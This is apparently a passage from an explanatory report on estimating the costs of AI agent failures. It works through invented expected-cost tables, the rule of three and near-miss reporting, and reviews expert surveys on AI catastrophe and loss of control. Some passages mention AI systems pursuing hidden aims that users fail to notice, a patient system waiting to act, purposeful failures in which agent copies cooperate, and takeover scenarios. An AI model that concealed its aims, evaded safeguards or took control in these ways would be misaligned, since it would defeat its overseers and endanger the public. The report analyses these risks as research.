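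Concealed failures are the hardest to count. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched the social network X for posts about AI systems that seemed to be pursuing hidden aims. This method finds a case only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and is free to share it, so it misses actions that a system successfully hides from its user. The study concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher, but that nobody can tell by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data.

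New reporting laws will fill only some of these gaps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require anyone to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. None of these laws would require a report about an agent that only wasted an afternoon.

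### A million tasks

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Failure | Chance per task | Cost of each | Expected cost per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproductive | 30% | $50 | $15 million |
| Fast damage | 0.01% | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Catastrophe, higher guess | 1 in 10 billion | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Catastrophe, lower guess | 1 in 100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 million |

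The expected cost of each kind of failure is its chance per task multiplied by its cost and by the number of tasks. Unproductive failures are 3,000 times as common as fast damage, but cost only seven and a half times as much in total. Catastrophe is by far the most expensive failure under the higher guess for its rate, but costs less than unproductive work under the lower one. The ranking changes at about 1.5 catastrophes per 100 billion tasks, and a log of a million tasks is too small to establish whether the true rate is above or below that.

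A database built from news reports would show very different proportions. If one in five cases of fast damage reached the news, but only one in 100,000 cases of wasted work did, the database would hold 20 cases of damage and three of wasted work. A reader might conclude that agents usually fail by causing damage.

The $50 average may be too low. Most unproductive failures waste a little time, but one might be a safety test that misses a dangerous flaw. If just three of the 300,000 unproductive failures cost $10 million each, they would add $30 million, twice the cost of all the rest. The cost of an idle failure can vary just as widely.

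People could recover from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Extinction or a permanent loss of control would cost far more, if either can be priced at all. Making the catastrophe ten times as costly has the same effect on the ranking as making it ten times as likely.

### What a clean record can show

It's tempting to answer that agents have already done a great many tasks without a catastrophe. If each task independently has a chance p of causing one, the chance of getting through n tasks safely is

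(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after n tasks without a catastrophe, you can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A billion safe tasks would therefore show only that the chance is below about 3 in a billion. That limit is 30 times the higher guess in the table and 300 times the lower one. At 3 in a billion, the expected cost per million tasks would be $3 billion. It would take 30 billion safe tasks to rule out the higher guess and 300 billion to rule out the lower one.

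Even this weak limit holds only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the billion tasks came in 1,000 batches, each run by copies of one model under the same conditions, so that a whole batch is either safe or not. We would then have only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit would be 3 in 1,000 per batch.

The rule also requires the systems to stay the same, so a new model, or an old model with new permissions, needs a new count. The rule doesn't help against the patient system that Yudkowsky describes.

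Near misses are more informative than failures that took effect, because there are more of them. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording failures that were caught before they took effect. Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, while reporting practices in AI are much less uniform.

Using near misses to estimate the chance of catastrophe still requires an assumption about how often the safeguards miss the same attempts. For example, one task in a million might include a catastrophic attempt, and each of three safeguards might miss 1% of attempts. The chance of catastrophe per task could then be anywhere from one in a trillion, if the safeguards fail independently, to one in 100 million, if they all miss the same attempts.

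### What experts expect

Because there are no AI catastrophes to count, researchers have asked experts to estimate their likelihood. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins only after the survey closed. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author says the disclosures would surely have influenced the results.

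This survey also covers speed in the most detail. Respondents ranked AI pushing decisions beyond the pace of human command as the top military risk, and 70% named speed as a main challenge of AI in cybersecurity. When asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI in a cyber operation, 48% said it would depend entirely on implementation, and nobody was highly confident. The people who might have to respond are worried about speed, but their answers don't show how long a response would take.

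The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts, "superforecasters" (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%.

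Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. That gives some support to expecting accidents. But an infrastructure error could be incoherent or result from a badly chosen goal, and a cyberattack could come from people misusing AI, so the answers can't be neatly sorted into incoherent and purposeful failures.

The institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

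| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters explained that faster AI progress leaves society less time to adapt. We can't infer from this whether the catastrophe itself would take an hour or five years.

Other groups give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers acknowledge that people who think the risk is tiny don't often attend such a summit. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and some wouldn't count a future in which AI was in charge but human values still shaped events.

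*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants saw one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

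The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" was highest, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). That interval shows the uncertainty about the group's average, not the range of individual answers. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

These figures are not directly comparable with the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.08% to 1% by 2030, because the two surveys covered very different events. A $100 billion cybercrime wave would count as catastrophic in one survey but fall far short of the threshold in the other. The choice of experts probably also affected the estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated only risks in their own field.

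The categories also don't correspond to the four kinds of failure. "Dangerous capabilities," for example, includes misuse by people, misaligned systems and malfunction. One participant described a coding agent's deletion of a database table as AI pursuing its own goal, because the deletion served a step in the agent's plan. Another person might call it an incoherent accident.

Older surveys of AI researchers produced lower medians. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high answers. Tim van Erven, who later regretted taking part, complained to Scientific American, in *AI Survey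 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen.

The same profession can look unconcerned when a survey asks a different question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential threat as their greatest worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something happening now, so the two results don't conflict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it.

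A 2020 survey came closest to asking which kind of catastrophe to expect. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios included a takeover of the kind Bostrom described and both of Christiano's stories, so the choice was partly between sudden and gradual catastrophes.

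The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" got 20%. Respondents disagreed a great deal despite the similar medians. More than three-quarters gave at least one scenario 5% or less, while every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Because they had to assume a catastrophe, their answers don't measure how likely one is.

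*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a still older survey, carried out in 2012 and 2013, that asked experts about takeoff speed, or how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. They expected it within 30 years.

None of these surveys gives a probability that advanced AI will do nothing. The nearest item is "lack of capability or robustness" in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which covers AI that doesn't work reliably. As with the other 23 risks, its estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% even with sensible precautions. That estimate includes harmful errors as well as useless work, so it doesn't show how often an agent would achieve nothing.

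In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger of AI worked together on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, while a tenfold difference in one probability was enough to change the ranking in the invented example, so expert opinion can't supply the figure missing there.

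### What would shift the odds

Expected harm depends on how often agents fail, how often a failure does harm, how much harm it does and how many tasks agents carry out. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* separates the first two because a failure that is harmless when a person has to approve the action may do harm when the system acts alone. Greater capability, wider permissions and more agents would affect each kind of failure differently.

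| Change | Unproductive or idle failure | Incoherent failure | Purposeful failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable agents | Rarer, but harder to spot | Rarer at each step, but tasks have more steps | Rarer only if the agents' goals improve, and more likely to succeed |
| Wider permissions | Somewhat rarer, with fewer waits for approval | About as common, but more damaging | Easier to carry out |
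| More agents | More in total, with more people relying on them | More in total, sometimes all at once | More chances, and more copies that could cooperate |

Capability has the least certain effect on purposeful failure. Grace points out that a disaster requires a certain degree of goal-directedness, and that nobody has established what it is. The next few improvements may only make today's agents more useful if they are far below that level, but a single improvement could matter more than all the previous ones if they are just below it.

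Suppose a better model halves unproductive failures but doubles the chance of catastrophe. With the table's lower guess, the change saves $7.5 million per million tasks but adds $10 million in expected losses from catastrophe. A hospital would probably still buy the model, because it would get the whole saving while the rest of the world bore nearly all the added risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem for developers, who pay for their own caution while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

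Permissions are easier to change than capability or goals. Suppose a hospital makes its agents wait for approval before any risky action. This prevents 99% of fast damage, saving $1.98 million, but stalls another 5% of tasks, costing $2.5 million, so the restriction isn't worth it on those figures. If it also cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, it saves another $1 million using the lower guess for that chance, or $10 million using the higher one, and becomes worthwhile. If the true chance were one in a trillion, it would save only another $100,000 and still lose money.

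More agents mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each task independently has a one in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.01% over a million tasks and 63% over 10 billion. If the agents are copies of one model and fail together, each failure also does more harm. For example, a hospital that runs out of gloves can't borrow any from neighbours that have run out too.

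Routine losses also grow with the number of tasks. In the invented example, unproductive failures cost an average of $15 per task. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 billion, which unproductive failures would match after about 670 million tasks. But if the catastrophe killed 800 million people, $1 trillion would amount to $1,250 per life. At $1 million per life, the same 1% chance would have an expected cost of $8 trillion, which unproductive failures would match only after more than 500 billion tasks.
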